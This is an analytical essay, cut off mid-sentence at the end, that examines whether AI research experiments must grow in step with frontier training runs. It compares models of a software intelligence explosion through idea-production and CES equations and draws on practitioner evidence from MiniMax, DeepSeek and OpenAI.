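# Whether AI experiments must grow with frontier training runs: an assumption in models of AI takeoff

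## How takeoff models represent experiments

"Takeoff" is the period when AI systems go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Takeoff models are sets of equations for how fast this would happen once AI systems do the AI research themselves. Much of the argument concerns a special case in which nobody adds hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) introduced the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. The opposite outcome is a "fizzle", in which automation temporarily speeds up progress before it slows.

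The premise that AI systems do the research is already partly true. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to the report, AI systems completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

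Definitions of an "explosion" differ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case in which the growth rate keeps rising with no growth in outside inputs. Chan and colleagues use "explosion" to mean years of progress in months or less. All of these involve acceleration that feeds itself, which a shortage of experiments could stop. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists shortages of data, training compute, inference compute or experiments as possible reasons the acceleration might fizzle out, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

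Takeoff models usually represent better software as an increase in software efficiency, written A, which is how much capability a unit of computation provides. If A doubles, a given capability takes half the computation. Cunningham and colleagues offer one crude measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. That time fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by A. If A triples, a company can use the same chips to train a model that would previously have required three times as many.

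A's general growth rate is much less certain. In a February 2026 essay, the research group Epoch AI put its best guess at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

### Why AI research runs on experiments

Researchers mostly cannot tell by reasoning alone whether a new architecture, data mix or training method will help. To test each change, they use chips to train one model with it and one without it, then compare the two.

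Comparing methods on small models takes little compute, but the results can be misleading about large ones. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on software ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Ideas can also look useless at small scale but help at large scale. Training a model on human ratings of its answers, or training it to reason at length before answering, would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, but both probably matter a great deal for models the size of GPT-4. A lab that tested only tiny models might have rejected both ideas.

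Takeoff models divide a company's compute by use. Training compute (K_tra) goes to the frontier training run, which produces the company's next leading model. Research compute (K_res) is available for experiments. Inference compute (K_inf) runs finished models, which after automation include the AI researchers.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, but also for synthetic data and for models that the companies never released, so not all of it counts as K_res. These are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the computation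 performed is probably lower. Some of the experiments are rehearsals for the final run, which Epoch AI reports the industry often calls ["derisking runs"]().

Automation would presumably change how AI companies divide their compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will use about 35% of its compute for research experiments, about 20% for training runs, and only 5–10% for running its AI researchers.

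### The idea-production equation

Economists have long modelled how research effort turns into better technology, and takeoff modellers borrow their equation. The version in Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, comes to this:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(experiments, labour)^λ

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency improves. The constant θ on the right sets the overall productivity of research.

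The term A^φ captures how past progress affects new progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, θ · A^(φ−1) · F^λ. If φ is below 1, the same research effort produces a smaller percentage gain as A rises. With φ = 0, for instance, every doubling of A halves the growth rate. Economists have found this effect, known as "ideas get harder to find," in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Whitfill and Wu consider φ above 1 fairly implausible for AI, since a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without any automation.

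F is research effort, which the company produces by combining experiments with labour. The exponent λ is a penalty for doing research in parallel, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort gives only twice the pace.

The two exponents combine into one number, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/(1−φ)

If research effort grows at a steady rate, solving the equation gives A^(1−φ) proportional to F^λ, so A is proportional to F^r, where r = λ/(1−φ). This makes r the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Doubling cumulative effort doubles A if r = 1 and quadruples it if r = 2.

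Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, but the 90% intervals for two of the three reach well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1 in their rough calibration. All of these values come from historical data, from a period when companies were adding chips as fast as they could. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates may attribute to research effort some progress that came from the added chips, which would make r too high for a world with fixed hardware.

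### When the researchers are software

Before automation, labour means people, and the number of people has nothing much to do with A. Afterwards it does. Suppose an AI system can fully replace a human researcher and takes c units of compute to run. Whitfill and Wu then write labour as

L = H + A · K_inf/c

where H is the human staff. If a company's chips can run a million AI researchers today and A doubles, the same chips can run two million. The human term soon stops mattering, and labour grows in proportion to A.

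The figure of one million is, if anything, low. Chan and colleagues start from OpenAI's capacity to generate about 10^13 tokens (word fragments) a day. They equate a day of one researcher's work with roughly 500,000 tokens, which implies about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

A was introduced as a measure of how efficiently a company can *train* a model, but here it counts how many copies the company can *run*. Chan and colleagues consider the two cases separately. If software gains reduce the compute needed to run a model, the company can run proportionally more copies. If the gains make training more efficient, the company gets smarter AI researchers instead of more of them, and treating this as a larger workforce assumes that the extra intelligence is worth a proportional number of extra researchers. They call that assumption "potentially questionable". It could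 overstate the value of the extra intelligence, or understate it if no number of mediocre researchers can match one brilliant one.

Grant the proportionality, and the loop closes. Higher A means more labour, and more labour raises A. If labour were the only input, progress would accelerate whenever r was above 1. Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and 1−φ = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the next doublings take about 3.4 months and 2.6 months, and progress is running at ten times its original pace within about a year and a half. (A λ of 1.40 is a generous figure. It means that extra researchers more than pull their weight, where Whitfill and Wu cap λ at 1.)

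That calculation leaves out compute, as Chan and colleagues say. Twenty million researchers would all be competing for the same chips to test their ideas.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

How much the queue matters depends on F. Modellers usually give it a form that economists use for factories, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function:

F = [γ · K^ρ + (1−γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

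K is the experimental input, L is labour, and γ sets the weight on each. The parameter ρ controls how easily one can replace the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent.

If σ is above 1, experiments and labour are substitutes. Enough clever researchers can make up for scarce experiments by designing them better, choosing them more carefully and stopping unpromising ones early. If σ is below 1, they are complements. Extra labour still helps, but researchers still need to run experiments, so with K fixed, F cannot rise above a certain limit however much labour is added. If σ is exactly 1, there is no such limit, though each extra researcher adds less than the last.

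Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through a case with ρ = −0.2 and equal weights. At K = 1 and L = 1, F = 1. If K stays at 1 while L grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and F approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32, so extra labour can speed up progress at most 32-fold. The speed-up approaches this limit slowly. It is about 2.8 with ten times the labour, about 10 with a thousand times, and about 24 with a million times.

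This corresponds to a σ of about 0.83, not far below 1. Such mild complementarity would allow a dramatic speed-up before research effort reached its ceiling. After that, effort would stop growing while ideas kept getting harder to find, and progress would fizzle out. The figure of 32 also treats F as the pace of progress, which means setting λ = 1. With λ = 0.5, the ceiling would be the square root of 32, or less than 6.

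Relying heavily on the exact shape of this curve would be a mistake. As Forethought points out, economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but takeoff modellers apply it to million-fold changes. Cunningham and colleagues do not think the form of the true function is obvious. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ in AI research fall on opposite sides of 1 because they are based on different measures of the experimental input.

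### What counts as one experiment

So far K has been a vague "experimental input". Researchers learn from results, and the number of results a company can get is its research compute, K_res, divided by the compute needed for a useful experiment. Setting K equal to K_res would be easier, but it leaves out the compute needed per experiment, which still has to be estimated.

Suppose a company has as much compute for research as for training. If an experiment has to be 1% of the size of a frontier training run to reveal anything about the frontier, the company can run 100 experiments.

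Suppose both budgets then grow tenfold. If a useful experiment must still be 1% of a frontier run, each experiment will be ten times as large, and the company can still run 100. If experiments of the old size are still as informative, it can run 1,000. If experiments must grow only threefold, it can run about 330.

The CES function represents this difference as different values of K. With σ at 0.83, the company limited to 100 experiments can still reach at most 32 times the original pace, while the company with 1,000 can reach at most 320 times.

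In a software intelligence explosion, effective compute grows while the number of chips stays fixed, and the same distinction applies. Suppose software efficiency, A, rises tenfold. An experiment on a model of a given capability now takes a tenth of the physical compute it did, so the company can run ten times as many. A near-frontier experiment, one that uses 1% of the compute of the current frontier run, takes as much physical compute as before. Better software has made the experiment more powerful, but it has made the frontier run more powerful by the same factor.

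Chan and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the compute for experiments has to grow with frontier training runs. Chan's coauthors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies run these experiments.

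## The view that experiments must grow with frontier training runs

On one view, the number of near-frontier experiments limits AI progress, so every useful experiment needs more compute as frontier training runs grow. From the limited data available, Chan and colleagues conclude that better software alone could not set off an intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs.

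Few people defend the view in exactly this form. In Forethought's analysis, Tom Davidson attributes it to a hypothetical "smart" sceptic and then rejects it. Whitfill and Wu model it as an alternative to their baseline, which uses raw compute as the input, and say it is not obvious which is correct. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites them as arguing that compute and labour are complements for frontier experiments, but omits that their baseline gave the opposite result. People who train large models come closest to holding the view, but they mostly describe particular failures rather than claim that experiments must grow in proportion to training runs.

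### Two versions of the formula

Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x · K_res/K_tra

The ratio K_res/K_tra is the number of full-size frontier runs that a company could do with its research compute. The extrapolation factor, x, is how many times smaller than a frontier run an experiment can be and still inform frontier training. If researchers can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier run, x is 1,000, and a company that splits its compute equally between research and training can run 1,000 useful experiments. If researchers cannot extrapolate at all, x is 1 and the company can run only one.

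Davidson used a similar formula in an online exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

E = 100 · C_t/C_f

Here C_t is the company's total compute and C_f is the compute of its frontier run. The 100 corresponds to x and comes from setting the size of a near-frontier experiment at 1% of a frontier run. Unlike Whitfill and Wu, Davidson counts all of the company's compute, not just the compute used for experiments. With the split that AI 2027 projects, about 35% for experiments and 20% for training, Whitfill and Wu's formula gives 175 experiments when x is 100, and Davidson's gives 500. As long as the split stays the same, the two numbers rise and fall together.

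E then replaces K, the experimental input, in the function F for research effort. Software efficiency, A, cancels out of E because it multiplies both research compute and training compute.

### Why a constant x changes nothing

Whitfill and Wu say that the value of x "does not really matter" as long as it is a fixed number. This may be surprising, because a company that can learn from runs a thousandth of the frontier size would seem less vulnerable to a chip shortage than one that needs runs a tenth of the frontier size.

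To see why, take the case of complements (σ below 1) with practically unlimited labour. The ceiling on research effort is now

F_max = γ^(1/ρ) · x · K_res/K_tra

With hardware and its division fixed, the right-hand side is constant. A larger x raises the ceiling, but if φ is below 1, progress still slows toward zero beneath it.

If x has always had the same value, it is little more than a unit of measurement. A sudden improvement in x would matter more. Suppose automated researchers could immediately extrapolate ten times further than people could. At the ceiling, the growth rate of A would rise by a factor of 10^λ, and A would have to grow by a further factor of 10^r before its growth rate returned to where it was. With r at 1.4, that is about 25-fold. At the tenfold annual growth that Epoch AI thinks most likely today, a 25-fold gain takes about 17 months. Getting it in a few weeks would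 be dramatic, and several such jumps might amount to an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, but the acceleration would sustain itself only if x kept rising.

Whitfill and Wu's example of a fixed x is a world in which AI systems are no better than humans at extrapolating. This is an awkward assumption about systems that are supposed to surpass humans at research. To defend it, one has to argue that small runs do not contain the effects that matter at large scale, so even a brilliant researcher could not find them there. Most of what practitioners say in support of large experiments is evidence that small runs lack these effects.

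### What goes wrong in small experiments

A well-documented example comes from the Chinese company MiniMax. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, written in October 2025 by MiniMax's pretraining lead, Haohai Sun, explains why the company abandoned a design that needed less computation. A language model uses attention to relate each word of a text to the others, and the computation needed for full attention grows with the square of the text's length. MiniMax had tried a hybrid that replaced much of full attention with an approximation that needed less computation. In small models, the hybrid did as well as full attention on the standard tests of the time, but at larger scale it had clear deficits in multi-step reasoning.

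MiniMax's engineers then developed small-scale measures of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Sun did not know whether those measures would still predict performance at an even larger scale, or whether other weaknesses would appear, because MiniMax had not run the experiments. Once a large run has exposed a problem, researchers can often study it with little compute, but they may need the large run to discover it.

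It is easy to read too much into this episode. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), by a member of a team building similar hybrids, argued within days that MiniMax had not ruled out efficient attention. By May 2026, according to VentureBeat, MiniMax was preparing a model with a new form of sparse attention, another way to reduce the computation that attention requires. Some of the failures also depended more on the length of the text than on the size of the training run. One variant, which let the model attend only to nearby words, fell from 90 to 72 on a test with very long inputs. In principle, a company could find that kind of failure by testing a fairly small model on long texts.

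Sun also gives a statistical reason for large experiments. As tasks get harder, the compute needed to get a significant result "grows astronomically". Suppose a new method improves a model's success rate by a fifth. If the model goes from solving 50% of problems to solving 60%, about 400 attempts with each method will usually be enough to detect the difference. If it goes from 1% to 1.2%, it takes about 40,000. Researchers can sometimes avoid this by finding an easier measure that tracks final performance, but Sun says they have not found one for every task.

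Other failures are engineering problems. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 needed more compute than the company had in any one cluster, so the team trained it across several and changed how their system kept track of the run. *GPT 4.5*, a set of annotated quotations from the team's 2025 account, describes a crash that occurred once every hundred or thousand steps and would have been very easy to dismiss. A 100-step test would miss a one-in-a-thousand fault about nine times out of ten. The team said they did "a number of very large de-risking runs" beforehand, but they still found problems during the final run, and fixing them brought a big gain in performance.

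This is good evidence that companies need large rehearsals when they build larger clusters, but weaker evidence about a software intelligence explosion, in which the number of chips stays fixed. Engineers who already know how to run a cluster would not have to relearn it for each new model. Some problems would still return because they come from the algorithms. Sun reports that MiniMax had serious trouble with numerical precision while training an earlier model, and says that optimisation problems "often only surface at scale". If automated researchers kept inventing new algorithms, each might bring new problems.

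### Methods that need a capable model

Reinforcement learning provides a different argument. It rewards a model's successful attempts at problems, so a model that almost never succeeds leaves almost nothing to reward. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in 16 attempts less than 2% of the time, compared with 97% for a model with a one-in-five chance.

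*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, says that the researchers first tried small models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Neither made meaningful progress on a mathematics competition that the team used as its main test. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and could not make good use of the extra reasoning. The team moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and advised others to use sufficiently large models when testing reinforcement learning from scratch.

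But the small models lacked a certain level of capability, which is different from a certain fraction of frontier scale, and experiments at a fixed level of capability need less compute as software improves. The view that experiments must grow *in proportion* to frontier runs requires a succession of such thresholds, with each important new method needing a more capable model than the last. AI research may work that way, but one threshold is not enough to show that it does.

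### Why companies keep buying chips

The last argument is economic and starts from a problem for the view that raw compute is the bottleneck. Chips have become much cheaper per computation, while researchers have not. If compute and labour were strong complements, companies would have little use for extra compute without extra people, so cheaper chips should have reduced compute's share of their budgets. Greenblatt pointed out that this prediction seems very false.

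Davidson replied that the objection fails if the input is near-frontier experiments. Suppose the price of a computation halves while the frontier run grows eightfold. A near-frontier experiment then costs four times as much, so companies have to spend far more on compute to keep E constant. If they cannot do without experiments, compute will take up more of their budgets. This pattern underlies Whitfill and Wu's finding that near-frontier experiments and labour are complements.

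*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Researchers described compute as a limiting factor in 11 of the interviews, though some saw this as an engineering challenge that more scaling could solve. In ten interviews, researchers described a trade-off between using limited compute for a company's own research and using it to serve customers.

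None of this shows how large an experiment has to be. A lab that learned everything from tiny runs would also want more chips to do more tiny runs. The rising share of spending is stronger evidence than the complaints, but it could also have other explanations, such as the returns to training and selling larger models.

### A lab of slow researchers

Greenblatt proposed a thought experiment that further challenges the view. In it, an AI company has the same resources as OpenAI, including its compute, but its staff are aliens whose brains work ten times more slowly. The best of them is about as good a researcher as OpenAI's median technical employee. Greenblatt thinks this company would make much slower progress, perhaps ten times slower. By symmetry, a company whose staff were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as its best, should progress perhaps ten times faster or more. It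 would be surprising if the benefits of better researchers ran out at exactly the level of OpenAI's staff.

Davidson replied on behalf of the near-frontier view that the aliens would not ask for more chips, because they would not have time to write the code for all the experiments their chips could run. Human researchers do ask for more, which suggests that experiments already limit them. The value that companies place on extra compute is evidence that labour helps up to the current human level and not much beyond. This is less of a coincidence than it might seem, because companies choose how much to spend on staff and on chips, and they would be wasting money if they had far too much of either.

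Davidson then conceded that extra compute would probably help the aliens. They could run all their experiments at large scale, or set up an automated search through thousands of possible architectures, much as evolution produced intelligence through a vast number of trials and almost no thought. Davidson called the slow lab probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier view, though not a devastating one, since a defender can accept that the aliens would have no use for more compute.

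How much a defender has to accept depends on σ. If the slow staff count as a tenth of OpenAI's labour, then on the earlier curve, with σ at 0.83 and equal weights, the aliens make progress at 28% of OpenAI's pace. Doubling their experiments speeds them up by 29%, compared with 40% for OpenAI, so extra compute still helps them substantially. If σ is zero, they need experiments and labour in fixed proportions, so they make progress at a tenth of OpenAI's pace and doubling their experiments does nothing.

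Whitfill and Wu's estimate for near-frontier experiments is close to zero, and the thought experiment counts most strongly against values in that range. A defender could use 0.83 instead and agree that the aliens would welcome more chips, but would then have to accept the 32-fold speed-up that this value allows.

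## The view that smaller or cheaper experiments are enough

Critics of the near-frontier view deny that useful experiments must use a fixed share of the compute in a frontier training run. Eth and Davidson describe three ways a company could keep learning with a fixed stock of chips. Its researchers could draw conclusions from smaller and smaller runs. Better software could reduce the compute needed for experiments at a given level of capability. Or the company could shift to research that needs few large training runs.

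### Learning from smaller runs

If researchers kept learning to extrapolate further, the extrapolation factor, x, would keep rising and raise the ceiling on research effort without new chips.

Researchers already extrapolate from small models to larger ones to some extent. Language models tend to improve with training compute along fairly smooth curves, known as scaling laws. Chan and colleagues cite two studies of these curves as evidence that extrapolation from very small scales is possible. Eth and Davidson give the example of GPT-4, where OpenAI accurately predicted some of the model's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute.

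To test a new method this way, researchers can train models of several small sizes with and without it. At each size they calculate the method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. Suppose the gain is 0.8 at a hundred-thousandth of frontier compute, 1.0 at a ten-thousandth and 1.25 at a thousandth. The method hurts at the smallest size and makes no difference at the next, but its gain grows by a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. If the trend continues, the gain at the frontier will be about 2.4. So researchers can discover a method with small models even if it doesn't help small models, as long as the trend holds.

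Forecasting the difference between two training recipes is harder than forecasting how one will perform, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, because the difference may be smaller than the error in either forecast.

AI systems might become much better than people at choosing experiments. Greenblatt suggests training them to predict experimental results, then using their predictions to decide which experiments are worth running. An AI system can study the outcomes of tens of thousands of experiments, which no human can do, and each outcome shows clearly whether a prediction was right. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will work. But all of the training data would come from past experiments, and in a software intelligence explosion the frontier keeps moving to levels of effective compute where there are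 no past results.

Some experiments may also be too small to extrapolate from. In the exchange with Greenblatt, Davidson accepted that experiments below some size, such as a billionth of a frontier run, might teach researchers nothing, but he doubted that such limits would matter before progress had sped up tenfold. A billionth of a run of 10^26 operations is 10^17 operations, which a single modern chip can do in minutes. If the limit were that low, experiments at 1% of the frontier could shrink by seven orders of magnitude before reaching it.

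But the floor could be far higher for some methods. MiniMax's engineers couldn't extrapolate their hybrid design's weakness in multi-step reasoning from smaller runs, because they only learned what to measure after a large run. Once researchers reach a floor like this, x stops rising and the argument for a fixed number of near-frontier experiments applies.

### Cheaper experiments at a given capability

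In Forethought's analysis, Davidson starts from the premise that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can use the same compute to run twice as many experiments on equally capable models. Labour and experiments then both grow during a software intelligence explosion, so sceptics can't assume that one of them stays fixed. Eth and Davidson imagine algorithms so efficient that any researcher with a laptop could run an experiment that trains a model of GPT-3's size.

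A sceptic might reply that researchers will need more experiments as ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson answer that this would stop progress only if the number of experiments needed rose faster than the compute used by each one fell.

The paper's own footnote contains a better objection. If the frontier is a "GPT-12-sized" system, experiments on GPT-3-sized systems may not be very informative, and researchers may have to train something like GPT-10 instead. If each generation takes 100 times the effective compute of the one before, a GPT-10 experiment would use a ten-thousandth of the compute of a GPT-12 run, and a company could run thousands of them. But if researchers always need a model two generations behind the frontier, the number of experiments they can run never grows.

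With fixed hardware, experiments that need less compute are still subject to the limits of extrapolation. Suppose software efficiency, A, rises 1,000-fold while the frontier run keeps using the same physical compute. A fixed-capability experiment that used to take 1% of the frontier run's compute now takes 0.001%. The company can run 1,000 times as many, but the frontier run is now 100,000 times larger than each experiment, up from 100 times. For researchers to learn as much about the frontier from the extra experiments as they did from the old ones, x has to rise as fast as A.

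Davidson's argument is stronger when researchers want to learn about something other than the frontier. For example, a company might want to run its existing AI researchers more cheaply without making them more capable. Experiments on models of that capability would stay relevant however far A rose, and the company could use the savings to run more copies. It could even stop advancing its frontier model for a while and work only on reducing these running costs.

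Davidson has suggested the intermediate possibility that an experiment's usefulness depends partly on its share of the frontier run and partly on its own size, since GPT-2-sized experiments might remain useful in some ways as frontier models grow. A small model may be enough to test whether a new program does the same arithmetic faster, but testing whether a training method improves long chains of reasoning requires a model that can produce them.

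### Using a model and training one

Greenblatt raises the complication that if a company uses 20% of its compute to run AI researchers and the rest for experiments, each researcher has only four times as much compute for experiments as for its own thinking. As software improves, the company can run more researchers, and each gets a smaller share of the chips.

How much this matters depends on the kind of experiment. Some experiments take a fixed number of steps on an existing model, such as having it answer 10,000 questions or training it a little further. As long as the model stays a fixed distance above or below the AI researchers in capability, the cost of these experiments falls in step with the cost of running the researchers. Greenblatt expects the cost of training a model from scratch to fall more slowly.

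Greenblatt's rough guess at the difference is that doubling training efficiency is about as hard as cutting the compute needed to run a model by a factor of 2.4. If so, equal effort on both would cut the compute needed for training about 40-fold by the time it had cut the compute needed to run a model 100-fold. The company could then run 100 times as many AI researchers, each with a hundredth of the experiment compute that each had before. Each could do as many fixed-step experiments as before, but only 40% as many training runs to a given capability. The frontier run would still use as much compute as before, so a run that took the same share of a researcher's compute as before would be 100 times smaller relative to it.

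The guess is rough. Greenblatt considers anything from 1.4-fold to fourfold plausible, and if the figure is below twofold, training would get cheaper faster than running a model would.

Greenblatt concludes that automated research might have to rely mostly on experiments that don't train models from scratch, or adapt to training runs that keep shrinking relative to the frontier. Greenblatt considers this a somewhat important concern, but not a dealbreaker for a substantial number of orders of magnitude of growth. The problem also shrinks to the extent that a company uses better software to make its AI researchers smarter instead of more numerous, because fewer researchers then share the chips.

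Compute per researcher is an imperfect measure of how much a company can learn, because a hundred researchers can plan one training run together and each study a different aspect of its results. The mix of experiments may also change. If more of the experimental compute went to running models to produce training data, and less to testing new architectures, the cost of more of the work would fall along with the cost of the researchers. But someone must still occasionally train the better model that the next round of fixed-step experiments depends on, and that run may need trial runs of its own.

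### Research that needs few large runs

Some of the possible gains come from wasting less compute. Eth and Davidson expect abundant AI researchers to catch bugs and design flaws before an experiment starts, choose more promising ideas, and analyse each result in depth alongside all earlier ones. The AI researchers could also watch every run constantly and stop it as soon as it had produced the important results.

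Early stopping alone could greatly increase the number of experiments a company can run. Suppose researchers can recognise nine out of ten experiments as failures after a tenth of their planned length. The average experiment then uses 19% of its planned compute, so the company can run about five times as many. The gain cannot exceed tenfold, however many failures they stop, unless they learn to recognise failures sooner. Removing bugs has a similar limit, since it can save only the compute that the bugs were wasting.

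In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers disagreed about the effect of making every experiment as informative and efficient as today's best. Some thought it would be small, while others thought it could be very significant. Small experiments would probably benefit more than large ones, because most of their cost tends to come from the time spent writing code, which AI systems could cut, and because engineers already remove most bugs at small scale before starting a large run. The interviews did not settle to what extent many small experiments could replace a large one.

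Choosing better experiments may have more potential than running them more efficiently. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its top employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that researchers' judgement matters a lot even within the human range.

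A company could also improve its models without training new ones from scratch. It could write better prompts, fine-tune an existing model with a relatively short period of further training, or build scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps. Eth and Davidson point out that experiments on these methods generally don't need much compute, and think the methods may continue to bring substantial gains. But Davidson has acknowledged that the returns might diminish steeply if the underlying model stays the same. If so, the company will eventually have to train a new one, and it will want to know which architecture and data to use.

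Data work is harder to classify. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data instead of better algorithms. AI systems can write, check and filter data without training anything. But researchers usually have to train a model on the data to find out whether it helps, and they again have to decide how large that model should be. Epoch AI also suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few improvements whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. It treats these as a compute bottleneck, because a company with fixed hardware could not keep scaling them up.

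Eth and Davidson even consider a future in which AI researchers abandon machine learning and design systems explicitly, without training them. This would reverse a trend of several decades, in which methods that used more computation beat methods that relied on human knowledge. They reply that computation grew much faster than the supply of researchers in those decades. If chips stayed fixed while the number of AI researchers multiplied, methods that take a lot of thought but little computation might become competitive. That is possible, but nobody has shown that such methods could match today's models.

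### One workable route, or every input

The CES function with σ below 1 treats every input to research as essential. Davidson calls this a "weakest link" model and proposes a "strongest link" model instead, in which there may be several routes to superintelligence and a company needs only one to work. It might extrapolate from small runs, design far better experiments, build better scaffolding, or use its models to produce data for their successors. Each route would have its own elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, and the company would choose the one that made the best use of abundant labour. The bottleneck argument would succeed only if a shortage of compute blocked every route.

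Davidson supports this with economist Chad Jones's explanation of why labour and capital look easier to substitute for each other over long periods than short ones. A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't do much with them until it has more machines. But given time, its owners can find a production method that suits the workers and machines they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in this way within days or weeks, where a human industry would take years or decades.

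Having several routes helps most if they fail independently. If each of four independent routes had a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 76%. But extrapolation, early stopping and tests of new data all require small or short runs to predict the results of large ones. If small runs were misleading, these routes would fail together, and the combined chance would be closer to 30%.

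The routes may also be parts of one system that a company has to improve together. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI speeds up work on only one of two algorithms that a system needs. If each accounts for half of the system's compute, making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole. Progress comes in a "growth spurt" that ends when the other algorithm accounts for most of the compute. A spurt can also end because an algorithm is already near its limit. If the low-level code that does a model's arithmetic is 50% efficient, researchers can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes little compute, as when researchers make finished models run faster, and less with new architectures. On that view, small experiments could drive very rapid progress for a while and still leave unanswered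 the questions that take a lot of compute to test.

Eth and Davidson accept that working around a shortage of compute may itself slow research. To allow for fixed hardware, they lower their best guess for r, the returns to research effort, to between about 0.5 and 2. The low end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the high end if improvements such as prompting and scaffolding can yield large gains. Because r must exceed 1 for an explosion, the range allows for either an explosion or a fizzle.

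Davidson separately estimated a 10–40% chance that software alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks. After such a gain, a fixed-capability experiment that started at 1% of the size of a frontier run would be one ten-millionth of the size.

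## How software gains enter the equations and change the outcome

The two views disagree about what happens to the number of useful experiments when software improves and the chips stay the same. In the idea-production equation, this disagreement comes down to a single power of A. With fixed hardware and AI systems doing the research, the equation is

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(E, L)^λ, where L = A · K_inf/c

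E is whatever a modeller counts as the experimental input. If the model leaves out human staff, L grows in proportion to A, so the outcome depends on whether E also grows, and how fast.

### Three ways to count experiments

The raw-compute rule sets E = K_res. It measures research input by the amount of computation used, whatever researchers do with it. If the company buys no more chips and keeps the same share of its existing chips for research, E never changes. Whitfill and Wu use this rule in their baseline.

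The near-frontier rule sets E = x · K_res/K_tra. Better software multiplies the effective compute for research and for training alike, so A cancels:

x · (A · K_res)/(A · K_tra) = x · K_res/K_tra

Chan and colleagues say that efficiency gains do not *by themselves* resolve the bottleneck, and Whitfill and Wu make the same point in a footnote.

The fixed-capability rule sets E = A · K_res, with compute measured in units of what one experiment needs at the start. E rises in proportion to A under this rule, but does not change with A under the other two. Chan and colleagues list experiments that need less compute among several reasons why r, the returns to research effort, might be higher than existing estimates. Treating this effect as a correction to r understates its importance, because under the fixed-capability rule E grows without limit.

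The cancellation also depends on the company putting every software gain into a more capable frontier model. If the company instead froze the frontier at today's capability, the compute needed for a frontier run would fall as 1/A, and K_res/K_tra would rise in proportion to A. The near-frontier rule would then give the same result as the fixed-capability rule for as long as the freeze lasted. Moving chips from training to research also raises the ratio, but repeatedly halving K_tra soon leaves very little frontier training for the research to inform.

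### The test for acceleration

Progress accelerates when a 1% rise in A raises dA/dt by more than 1%, since only then does the growth rate, dA/dt divided by A, go up. To test for this in general, Cunningham and colleagues trace every route by which A affects dA/dt, multiply the elasticities (the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%) along each route, and add the results. A total above 1 means acceleration, exactly 1 means steady exponential growth, and below 1 means a fizzle.

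In the equation above, A has three routes:

- Past progress affects new progress directly, which contributes φ.
- Higher A means more labour. If S is the percentage by which research effort F rises when E rises by 1%, then 1% more labour raises F by (1 − S)%, because F has constant returns to scale. This route contributes λ(1 − S).
- Higher A may mean more experiments. If a 1% rise in A raises E by e%, this route contributes λSe.

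Progress therefore accelerates if

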